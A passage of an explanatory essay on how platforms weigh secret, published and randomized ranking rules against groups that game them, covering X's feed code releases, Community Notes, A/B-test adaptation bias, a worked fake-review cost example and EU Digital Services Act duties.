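The researchers also used 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to simulate applicants who guessed the lending rule from other people's results. When applicants had seen only a few results, the secret rule's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than a published rule's, and it rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have accepted. Even when they had seen 4,096 results, their wrong guesses raised the error rate by about 4 points. In another test, applicants learned only from their contacts on the site. Nearly all of one applicant's contacts had been turned down, so she changed her application and lost a loan she would have qualified for without the change. The applicants' responses were simulated, and the researchers used the site's own risk scores to judge who was qualified.

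Secrecy therefore does the most harm to people who see few outcomes, while an organized group may see thousands. But secrecy is easier to justify when most honest people can ignore the rule. The borrower in the loan example has to meet the lender's standard, whereas someone who posts holiday photographs doesn't need to adapt to a spam filter.

In Geary and Gouk's simulations, a hidden rule could do better than a published one as long as people did not share their results. The two papers disagree because Geary and Gouk chose each hidden rule to suit people who were unsure what it was, while the designer in Ghalme and colleagues' paper chose a rule for people who knew it, then hid it from them. Hiding a rule can help a designer who knows what people believe about it, but it also makes those beliefs harder to predict.

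### Random decisions

A designer can instead publish the odds and leave each decision to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half the people have the value 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have the value 2 and are qualified. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking a 2. If the designer accepts only 2s, everyone presents a 2, and the rule classifies half of them correctly, the same share as accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

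Now suppose the designer accepts all the 2s and a random half of the 1s. Faking would raise a 1's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, but that gain only equals the cost of faking, so in this model nobody does it. The rule is right about all the 2s and half the 1s, for an accuracy of 75%. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that, for a broad class of costs and a single feature, a rule that gives nobody a reason to fake achieves the highest possible efficiency.

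Randomness can also help in the cutoff example when faking a point costs only 0.1, which is too little for any cutoff to separate qualified people from unqualified ones. The designer could give people a 0.9% chance of acceptance for each point they score. Faking a point would then cost 0.1 and bring an expected benefit of 0.09, so nobody would fake. The rule would be right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the best fixed rule, which is to reject everyone. But it would reject 28% of qualified people by chance. When faking a point costs 1, a fixed cutoff of 70 makes no mistakes, so randomness could only add errors, though it might spare qualified people the expense of faking.

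Geary and Gouk study a simpler method, in which the designer publishes two rules and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose passing is worth 10, so satisfying only one of the rules is worth 5. The results depend on the cost of faking:

- If it costs 7 to satisfy either rule and 14 to satisfy both, people who would have gamed a single fixed rule now have no reason to try.
- If it costs 3 to satisfy either rule and 6 to satisfy both, people fake both, and the randomness achieves nothing.
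- If it costs 12 to satisfy either rule, nobody would have gamed a fixed rule in the first place.

The paper proves that the best randomized rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a designer can always put all the probability on a single rule. Mixing two rules helps most when both are accurate but people have to game them in different ways. In simulations on three data sets, a mixture of two rules raised accuracy by 8, 13 and 15 percentage points at the most favorable faking costs. At one faking cost, the mixture did slightly worse than the fixed rule. Mixing more than two rules added little. Pooling results did not remove the advantage of mixing, because past data cannot reveal the next random choice.

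These models give each person one attempt, but an organized group can try again. If a filter lets through a random half of the posts that break a rule, a group that submits the same post from ten accounts has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one past it. To prevent this, the platform would have to make one random choice for all copies of the post, so it would have to recognize them as copies. Sampling the raters, as Selvam and colleagues proposed for Community Notes, avoids this problem if the platform doesn't draw a new sample on request.

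The designer also has to keep the promise to be random. In Braverman and Garg's example, nobody fakes, so the designer could secretly accept only the 2s and be right every time. Once people noticed, they would start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Geary and Gouk suggest that outsiders may need to audit or verify the random choices. Another solution is to give the designer less precise information about people, so that there is no exact data to misuse. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, this also improves accuracy and treats groups more equally when some can fake more easily than others. With either solution, two people with the same qualifications may get different results, which the law may forbid in some settings.

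### X's feed code

X has published parts of its feed's code several times, which gives some idea of what happens when a platform abandons secrecy.

| Release | What X disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for training the ranking models, and the weights of different kinds of engagement | Trained models, user data and most of the code for detecting rule violations |
| 2025 | How labels from the Grok language model enter the feed, and the names of 30 weights | The weights' working values, the ranking models, and Grok's instructions |
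| January 2026 | A new design based on Grok, and the 15 actions it predicts | The weights' values, the trained model, its training data and the advertising code |

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analyzed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and considered the engagement weights the most important disclosure. The weights were not in the code, so X, then called Twitter, had to publish them separately. The code showed that the system multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. It did not show how many more people saw their posts, because reach also depends on how users respond.

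Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished feed back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had not released. The explicit boost for paying subscribers was gone, but the ranking model still received their status as an input, and no one could tell from the code whether this raised or lowered their scores. The release also did not define what Grok should label as "spam" or "slop". They also found 36 settings from old code the feed no longer used. Anyone who searched the files without checking this could have reported, or tried to exploit, a rule that no longer applied.

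The audit still found things that outsiders would have struggled to discover by watching the feed. When enabled, Grok labels posts as politically left, right or neutral, and the system can record how many of each a user sees. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking.

The January 2026 version relied even more on a learned model. PPC Land (2026) reports that X had removed all its hand-written features, and that Elon Musk had not kept his promise to include the advertising code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that any political bias would now be in the trained model and no longer visible in the code. For example, a model can learn to favor angry posts because they get replies, even if nobody wrote code to favor them.

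This limits auditors more than it limits groups that want attention. An auditor needs the model and its data to learn why the feed favors a post, while a marketer only needs to know what works and can find out by posting. Neither can be sure that X runs the published code. In July 2026 Musk promised to let outsiders check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Who used the code

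On August 13, 2026, X released its filtering code and the weights it was actually using, which made this version much more useful to anyone seeking attention. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, gave followers the same figure on the day of the release and warned that people who chased likes were "invisible." Two weeks later, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, wrote about what the code meant for promoting music. People had also searched the January version for ways to reach a larger audience, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that week.

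By December, a commentator named Mick was using an AI model to read every release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists a like as worth 0.708 points and a "not interested" response as worth −55.72. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a 1% chance of "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance of a like. The penalty had been −43.2 in August, and X had changed it four times since. Frequent changes make old advice less reliable, but they offer little protection if anyone can read the new numbers the same day.

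X had also added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post labeled as seeking replies gets no credit for the replies the model predicts. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was active, because the last switch was not in the public code. The code also mentions a check for "copy link bait", which you would expect people to post after reading that a copied link was worth 40 likes. But X may have planned the check before it published the weights.

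This is good evidence that people study the code and give advice based on it. It does not show how many posts changed or whether the advice worked. To find out, researchers could compare posts from before and after August 13 to see how often they asked readers to copy a link, and check whether such requests also rose on other platforms.

### Community Notes

X discloses more about Community Notes than about its feed, because it publishes the scoring code and the ratings. Publishing them makes it easy for attackers to prepare, but it also let Truong and colleagues discover how a minority could suppress notes. X added its filter based on solicited ratings after Selvam and colleagues showed how a group could fake agreement. Most of that team worked for X, so this is only partly a success for outside scrutiny.

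Publishing a rule is safer when the rule is hard to satisfy even for people who understand it. An attacker who reads the feed's code and learns that a copied link is worth 40 likes can immediately ask readers to copy links. Reading the Community Notes code helps less, because an attacker who learns that a note needs support from both sides still has to get that support or build accounts that can imitate it.

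### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much less than the publication of code. Bekavac and Mayer describe the main duties concerning recommender systems:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling.
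- **Article 40** lets regulators demand an explanation of a very large platform's recommender system. It also gives approved researchers access to nonpublic data that they need to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. The article does not mention source code, but nothing in it rules out access to code.

Platforms usually meet these duties with written documentation, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. X's code releases were voluntary and did not replace its other obligations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

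### Aims, signals, weights and thresholds

A platform can choose between secrecy and openness more easily if it decides separately for each part of a rule. It can publish its aims with little risk. For example, a platform might say that its feed is meant to show people posts they will later be glad they saw. Knowing this does not help a group fake such posts, and it gives everyone a standard for judging whether a group has gamed the feed.

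Publishing the signals is riskier, because a group can focus on the ones that are easiest to fake. But publishing them also helps honest people if the signals reflect real improvements, such as faster-loading pages. Article 27 already requires a plain account of the main signals.

Exact weights add less for ordinary users, who rarely need to know whether a reply counts as much as 10 likes or 20. They are more useful to a group deciding how to divide its effort, though a large group can estimate them by running its own tests. Researchers and regulators need them to check whether a feed serves its stated aim, and a platform can provide them in confidence under Article 40.

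The case for secrecy is strongest for live enforcement thresholds. A group that knows the exact score at which a filter removes posts can stay just below it, while most honest users are already far below it. Users whose posts the filter wrongly restricts need to know that this happened and how to appeal, but not what the threshold is. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows people whether it has restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). The tool could help a group with many accounts find the threshold by trial and error, as the hash marks in Roblox's chat filter did for its players. X could make this harder by limiting how often each account can check and by looking for accounts that check many near-identical posts.

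## Anticipating adaptation before changing an objective

Groups will respond to a rule change whether or not the platform publishes the rule, so designers need a way to predict the response. Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. The test shows how users react to existing posts but reveals little about what publishers and organized groups will post once everyone has the new version.

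### What an A/B test leaves out

Suppose a new ranking triples the reach of angry posts, and the platform tests it on 1% of users. A publisher's angry posts then reach only 2% more people in total, which the publisher is unlikely to notice. It therefore keeps writing for the old ranking, and the test compares two groups of users who are offered the same posts. After a full launch, angry posts would reach three times as many people, and the publisher would have a strong reason to write more of them.

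Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the resulting error as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ\*,

where ρ is the share of users who get the new version, τ_exp(ρ) is the effect that the test measures, and τ\* is the effect of a full launch after everyone has adapted. The researchers, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches but brought gains after both. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to ranking objectives also did better after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures for these gains, and other events after the launches could have contributed.

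Zheng and Zhao expect tests to understate the benefits of a new version, because they consider creators who adapt by making better use of it. If groups adapt by gaming it instead, tests will overstate the benefits.

Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot reliably predict the effects of a new policy from relationships in past data, because people made their past decisions under the old policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and high inflation would no longer go along with low unemployment.

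An A/B test is stronger evidence than past data, because random assignment rules out most coincidences. But it changes the rule only for the users in the test, while publishers still make their decisions under the old one. Economists who accept the Lucas critique try to base forecasts on things a policy does not change, such as what people want and what each option requires of them. Strategic classification similarly predicts people's responses by weighing the rewards of changing their behavior against the money or effort it takes.

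People also respond to what they believe about a rule. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm. Some tried to help it learn their tastes, and others tried to hide information from it. A platform that tests a change without announcing it will miss this effect too.

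### Tests that reach publishers

More elaborate experiments can measure part of what an ordinary A/B test misses. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) explains that a creator's experience depends on which viewers get the new version. LinkedIn therefore samples creators and changes the feeds of each creator's connections, so that the creator gets roughly the response that a full launch would bring.

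LinkedIn used this method on a ranking that favored creators who could otherwise expect little feedback. The number of creators who kept posting from week to week rose by 5.26%, according to *Feedback Shaping* (2021). A test of viewers alone could not have measured that. But creators share many connections, so the samples are small and the method tends to underestimate effects. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes an improved version, with which LinkedIn found gains in creators' retention and activity in a 14-day test. Two weeks may be enough to see whether creators post more, but a marketing agency could need longer to build a service around a new rule.

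In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) report a more direct test of producers. Facebook chose 2% of producers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more. They got the extra reach whatever they posted, so they had no reason to change their posts, and the result doesn't show that producers hardly respond to ranking. To measure adaptation, a test has to change which posts earn reach.

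A platform can also split creators and viewers together into separate markets, so that viewers with the new ranking see only creators subject to it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of the split itself on a short-video platform by using the same ranking in every market. For markets with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators available from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on new and unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a smaller market with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but many tests on creators are meant to measure effects on new and unfamiliar content.

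A bigger platform may not solve the problem. If viewers' enjoyment depends heavily on a few exceptional matches, Shen and colleagues' model gives a loss of

L(p) = 1 − p^(1/α),

where p is the share of creators left in the market, and a lower α means that exceptional matches matter more. With an α of 10, a market with a tenth of the creators loses about 21%, whether the platform has a million creators or a billion. Separate markets also work poorly for organized groups. A fan club will have members in several markets, and those who discover the new rule can tell the rest.

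Long holdouts, which keep some users on the old version for years, give users time to adapt. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure how much the ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. In Canada, for example, it added 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But if the ranking had also led politicians to write angrier tweets, both groups of users would have seen them, and the comparison would have missed this. The researchers acknowledge that indirect effects always reach the control group.

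A regional launch gives publishers in the region the full incentive to adapt. From October 2017 to March 2018, Facebook moved posts by publishers and other pages into a separate feed called Explore for users in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Nieman Lab reported that most news organizations' reach in those countries fell steeply, and that they could buy ads to return to the main feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, wrote in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* that surveys had found people less satisfied. He also acknowledged complaints that the test made important information harder to find. ETCentric's *Facebook Ends Test that Led to Surprise Rise in Fake News* reported that publishers said the test had led to more misinformation. Facebook avoided making the mistake worldwide, but people in the six countries were exposed to its effects. Mosseri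 did not say whether publishers there had changed what they posted.

A simpler test can detect some group behavior. In 2021 YouTube ran an experiment that hid the number of dislikes but kept the dislike button. Viewers became less likely to join dislike attacks, in which people try to drive up the count on a creator's videos. The change removed the attackers' reward immediately, so they could respond without first learning a new rule. YouTube then hid the count from all viewers, though creators can still see it for their own videos. Tubefilter (2024) describes a later study by Freimane, which found that uploads by women rose 8.4% after the change. A short test on viewers could hardly have measured that slower response by creators.

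### A procedure for changing a rule

Since no single test captures adaptation, designers need to combine experiments with some analysis beforehand. One reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the groups that will gain or lose from the new rule. Both have a reason to respond.
2. Find the cheapest way to raise the score, and estimate its cost. Groups will probably try that first, whether or not it improves anything.
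3. Simulate the responses, including how groups respond to one another. A campaign that pays for one group may not pay for ten.
4. Launch in stages, and expose some publishers fully to the new rule before everyone gets it. Otherwise they have little reason to adapt, and each stage is just a larger A/B test.
5. Track a measure of quality that the system does not optimize. The optimized score can rise through improvement or gaming, so it cannot distinguish between them.
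6. Look for correlated behavior. Each account in a campaign may look normal by itself.
7. Fix the conditions for reversal in advance. Managers become attached to numbers that a change has raised, as Facebook's did to comments after 2018.

### A search tool that favors first-hand advice

Suppose the company behind an AI search tool wants its product recommendations to rely more on people who have used the products. It plans to favor posts on community sites in which someone describes their own experience. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

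Forums and knowledgeable hobbyists would gain readers. Small companies with satisfied customers would gain sales, and so would companies willing to fake customer praise. Professional review sites would lose readers, and some might start writing posts that look like forum members' advice.

The cheapest way to benefit is probably to pay people to post as customers. A seller's monthly gain is

G = Q · r · b · m,

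where Q is the number of questions about that type of product, r is the share of answers that name the seller's product because of the planted posts, b is the share of those users who buy it as a result, and m is the profit per sale. Take a product type with 10,000 questions a month, a b of 2% and a profit of $20. If planted posts affect 1% of answers under the old ranking and 15% under the new one, the gain rises from $40 to $600. Twenty posts that survive the forum's moderation cost $10 each, or $200 a month. The seller would lose $160 a month under the old ranking but make $400 under the new one.

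The same formula shows how many product types are at risk. The change would lower a campaign's break-even point from 50,000 questions a month to about 3,300. If 40 product types get more than 50,000 questions and 300 get more than 3,300, campaigns would become profitable for 260 more types. The company could remove the profit in the 10,000-question case by raising the cost of a surviving post to $30, or by weakening the new preference until planted posts affect only 5% of answers.

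To simulate the response, suppose ten sellers compete and planted posts can affect at most 30% of answers altogether.

| Sellers who plant posts | Answers affected by each | Monthly gain for each | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | $600 | $400 |
| 2 | 15% | $600 | $400 |
| 3 | 10% | $400 | $200 |
| 4 | 7.5% | $300 | $100 |
| 5 | 6% | $240 | $40 |
| 6 | 5% | $200 | $0 |

Five sellers would join, and a sixth would only break even. Together they would plant 100 posts a month. If the forum gets 150 honest posts a month about these products, two in every five posts about them would be fake. The table leaves out the honest sellers' losses, which would give some of them another reason to join.

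The simulation also helps to plan the launch. If a share ρ of users gets the new ranking, the first seller's gain is $40 + $560ρ, which exceeds the $200 cost only when ρ is above about 29%, so tests on 1%, 5% and 20% of users would show pleased users and no new planted posts. The company could instead give everyone the new ranking for only 30 of the 260 newly exposed product types, chosen at random, and compare them with the other 230 after three months. Agencies that work for many kinds of seller might start planting posts in both groups, which would make the comparison less reliable.

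If the company optimizes users' immediate ratings of answers, it needs a different measure of quality. It could ask a random sample of buyers, two months later, whether the product did what the answer had led them to expect. If 80% normally say yes, the company would need about 1,100 buyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 75%, and more if buyers of the same product tend to agree.

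Even a tiny change can have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that altered at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to users. Total use rose about 2%, but use at night rose nearly 15%. A team that tracked only total use would have missed the much larger rise at night.

The company could look for correlated behavior with software that flags, say, 80% of planted posts and 2% of honest ones. If all 30 product types responded as in the simulation, they would have 3,000 planted posts and 4,500 honest ones each month. The software would flag 2,400 of the planted posts and 90 of the honest ones, or 33% of all posts in those types. In the other 230 types, it would flag 690 of 34,500 posts, or 2%, all of them honest. The difference between 33% and 2% is good evidence of campaigns. But a flag alone is a poor reason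 to punish anyone, because 780 honest posts would be flagged across all the types.

Before the launch, the company could commit to restoring the old ranking if buyers' satisfaction fell 5 points more than in the comparison group, or if the software flagged more than 10% of posts for two months in a row. It might keep the exact conditions secret, since a review site that had lost readers could plant crude fake posts to trigger the reversal. Restoring the old ranking would not delete the planted posts, so the company would also have to ask the forums to remove them.

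### How far to trust a simulation

The example depends heavily on its guesses. Liu and colleagues bought 13 planted posts for $14, so a post might cost about $1 instead of $10. Planting 20 posts would then have been profitable even under the old ranking, since it would have gained $40 and cost $20, and all ten sellers would join under the new ranking. A designer should run a simulation with a wide range of costs and see which conclusions hold.

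More detailed models can reveal incentives that a simple calculation misses. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, propose that platforms simulate creators' best responses as an audit before launch. In their model, the chance that a viewer c sees the post of creator i is

pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/t) / Σₖ exp(⟨c, sₖ⟩/t).

Here ⟨c, sᵢ⟩ measures how well the post matches the viewer's tastes, the sum covers all creators, and t controls how widely the system spreads attention. If two posts match a viewer at 0.9 and 0.6, the better match gets 95% of the viewer's attention when t is 0.1, but only 57% when t is 1.

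Hron and colleagues find that when the system spreads attention widely, creators do best with broadly appealing posts, because a close match to a few people's tastes brings little advantage. When the system concentrates attention on the best matches, creators specialize. A team that spread attention more widely to help unusual creators could therefore end up with blander posts. The model assumes that creators know the system, respond perfectly and fully control how it represents their posts. The researchers consider the last assumption perhaps the least realistic.

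Researchers can also use models to find remedies. The two shops in the earlier example kept rewriting their pages because each could always gain by another edit. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, prove that a search engine can make such editing eventually stop by adding fixed documents, at most one for each publisher. These documents work like a minimum score, so a publisher can't win an extra query with a brief mention just because its rivals neglected the subject. The search engine does not have to change its ranking formula. The result still assumes that publishers care only about first place.

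These models explain incentives, but they do not show how well simulations predict real events. A benchmark in *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, August 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Shu and Wei tested nine methods of evaluating rule changes on 72 cases drawn from public episodes, such as changes to rankings, payments and verification. They used a rubric to score how well each method identified who would adapt, how they would game the rule, and what work this would create for moderators.

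| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full simulation of actors' responses | 0.836 |
| Simulation without extra work for moderators | 0.730 |
| Simulation without gaming | 0.716 |
| Risk register (a list of hazards and remedies) | 0.670 |
| Diagram of causes and feedback | 0.589 |
| Forecast of engagement only | 0.369 |

The full simulation beat every other method in all 72 cases. But the rubric gives points for the same things that the simulation represents, so a method that leaves out gaming loses points on gaming. The simulation's average score also stayed between 0.829 and 0.842 across 20 kinds of platform, from search engines to delivery apps, which is suspiciously uniform because some of them must be harder to predict than others. The researchers also reused public episodes with different types of rule change, so the 72 cases are not independent.

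Shu and Wei acknowledge that they had no private platform data or independent expert coding, and that they did not test the method on future changes. They say their evidence does not support "exact forecasting". The benchmark gives some reason to ask how each group will respond instead of just listing risks, but not to trust a simulated number, such as five sellers or 100 posts. To test such numbers, platforms would have to record their predictions before a launch and compare them with what happened.

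### What the defenses cost

Requiring people to prove their identity would make it harder for one operator to run many accounts, but it would also drive away some honest people. Suppose it cut the planted posts in the example from 100 to 20 a month and the honest ones from 150 to 105. The planted share would fall from 40% to 16%, but readers would lose 30% of the honest posts. The loss could be worse for medical products, because people with embarrassing conditions may be less willing to give their names.

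Companies can also exaggerate this drawback to avoid a check they dislike. Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and push people toward less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and judged the site noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Age checks serve a different purpose from checks on coordinated accounts, but the dispute shows why a platform should measure how many people a check excludes.

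Judging posts by their text is less intrusive, but it is becoming less effective. Scott and Jahangir report that the online marketplace AliExpress found that generative AI was making fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. That makes patterns across accounts more important, but relying on them raises the risk of false accusations. For example, members of a patients' group may all post about the same device in one week because their newsletter mentioned it. A platform could reduce the harm by giving such posts less weight until a person has checked them, instead of banning the accounts.

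Staged launches also delay good changes. In the example, users of 230 product types would wait at least three months for advice that might be better. If Zheng and Zhao are right that tests often understate the benefits of a new version, a cautious company will also sometimes reject an improvement. The full procedure makes sense for a change that creates a large new reward, but it would be a poor way to handle an urgent rule during a disaster, when the platform may have to act first and review the effects afterward.

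### The European duty to assess risks first

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms and search engines to do some of this work. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks every year and before they deploy functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessments must cover deliberate manipulation, including bot networks and inauthentic accounts, as PPC Land's *systemic risk* explains. Companies must send the reports, including those made before a launch, to their national regulator and the European Commission without undue delay.

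The wording leaves it open to dispute when the duty applies. A new AI search tool is clearly a functionality, but a company might claim that a changed ranking weight in an existing feed is not. Facebook's 2018 change altered publishers' incentives without giving users a new feature. A regulator concerned with adaptation would have to look at how much a change alters incentives.

The published assessments contain little of the analysis that the procedure calls for. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed the platforms' second round of reports, from November 2025, in *From First to Second Iteration*. They found no substantive progress since the first round on risks to elections and public debate. Platforms still attributed risks mainly to "bad actors" and paid less attention to how their own designs contributed. In an earlier paper, the two groups wrote that the reports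 gave so little detail about remedies that outsiders could hardly judge whether the remedies worked.

The Commission has begun to challenge the quality of these assessments. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender might lead people into harmful sequences of similar videos. The case concerns the platform's design, not manipulation by a group.

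A case against Meta deals more directly with organized adaptation. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission thinks Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers had used repeatedly, such as AI-made images of public figures appearing to endorse an investment. It also says Meta failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of these ads. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports.

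The Commission suggests that Meta verify the identity of advertisers, which would exclude fewer ordinary people than checking everyone who posts. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Regulators could also ask Meta to estimate in each year's report what it costs scammers to place an ad and to forecast how they will respond to its next defense, then check both against the following year's report.
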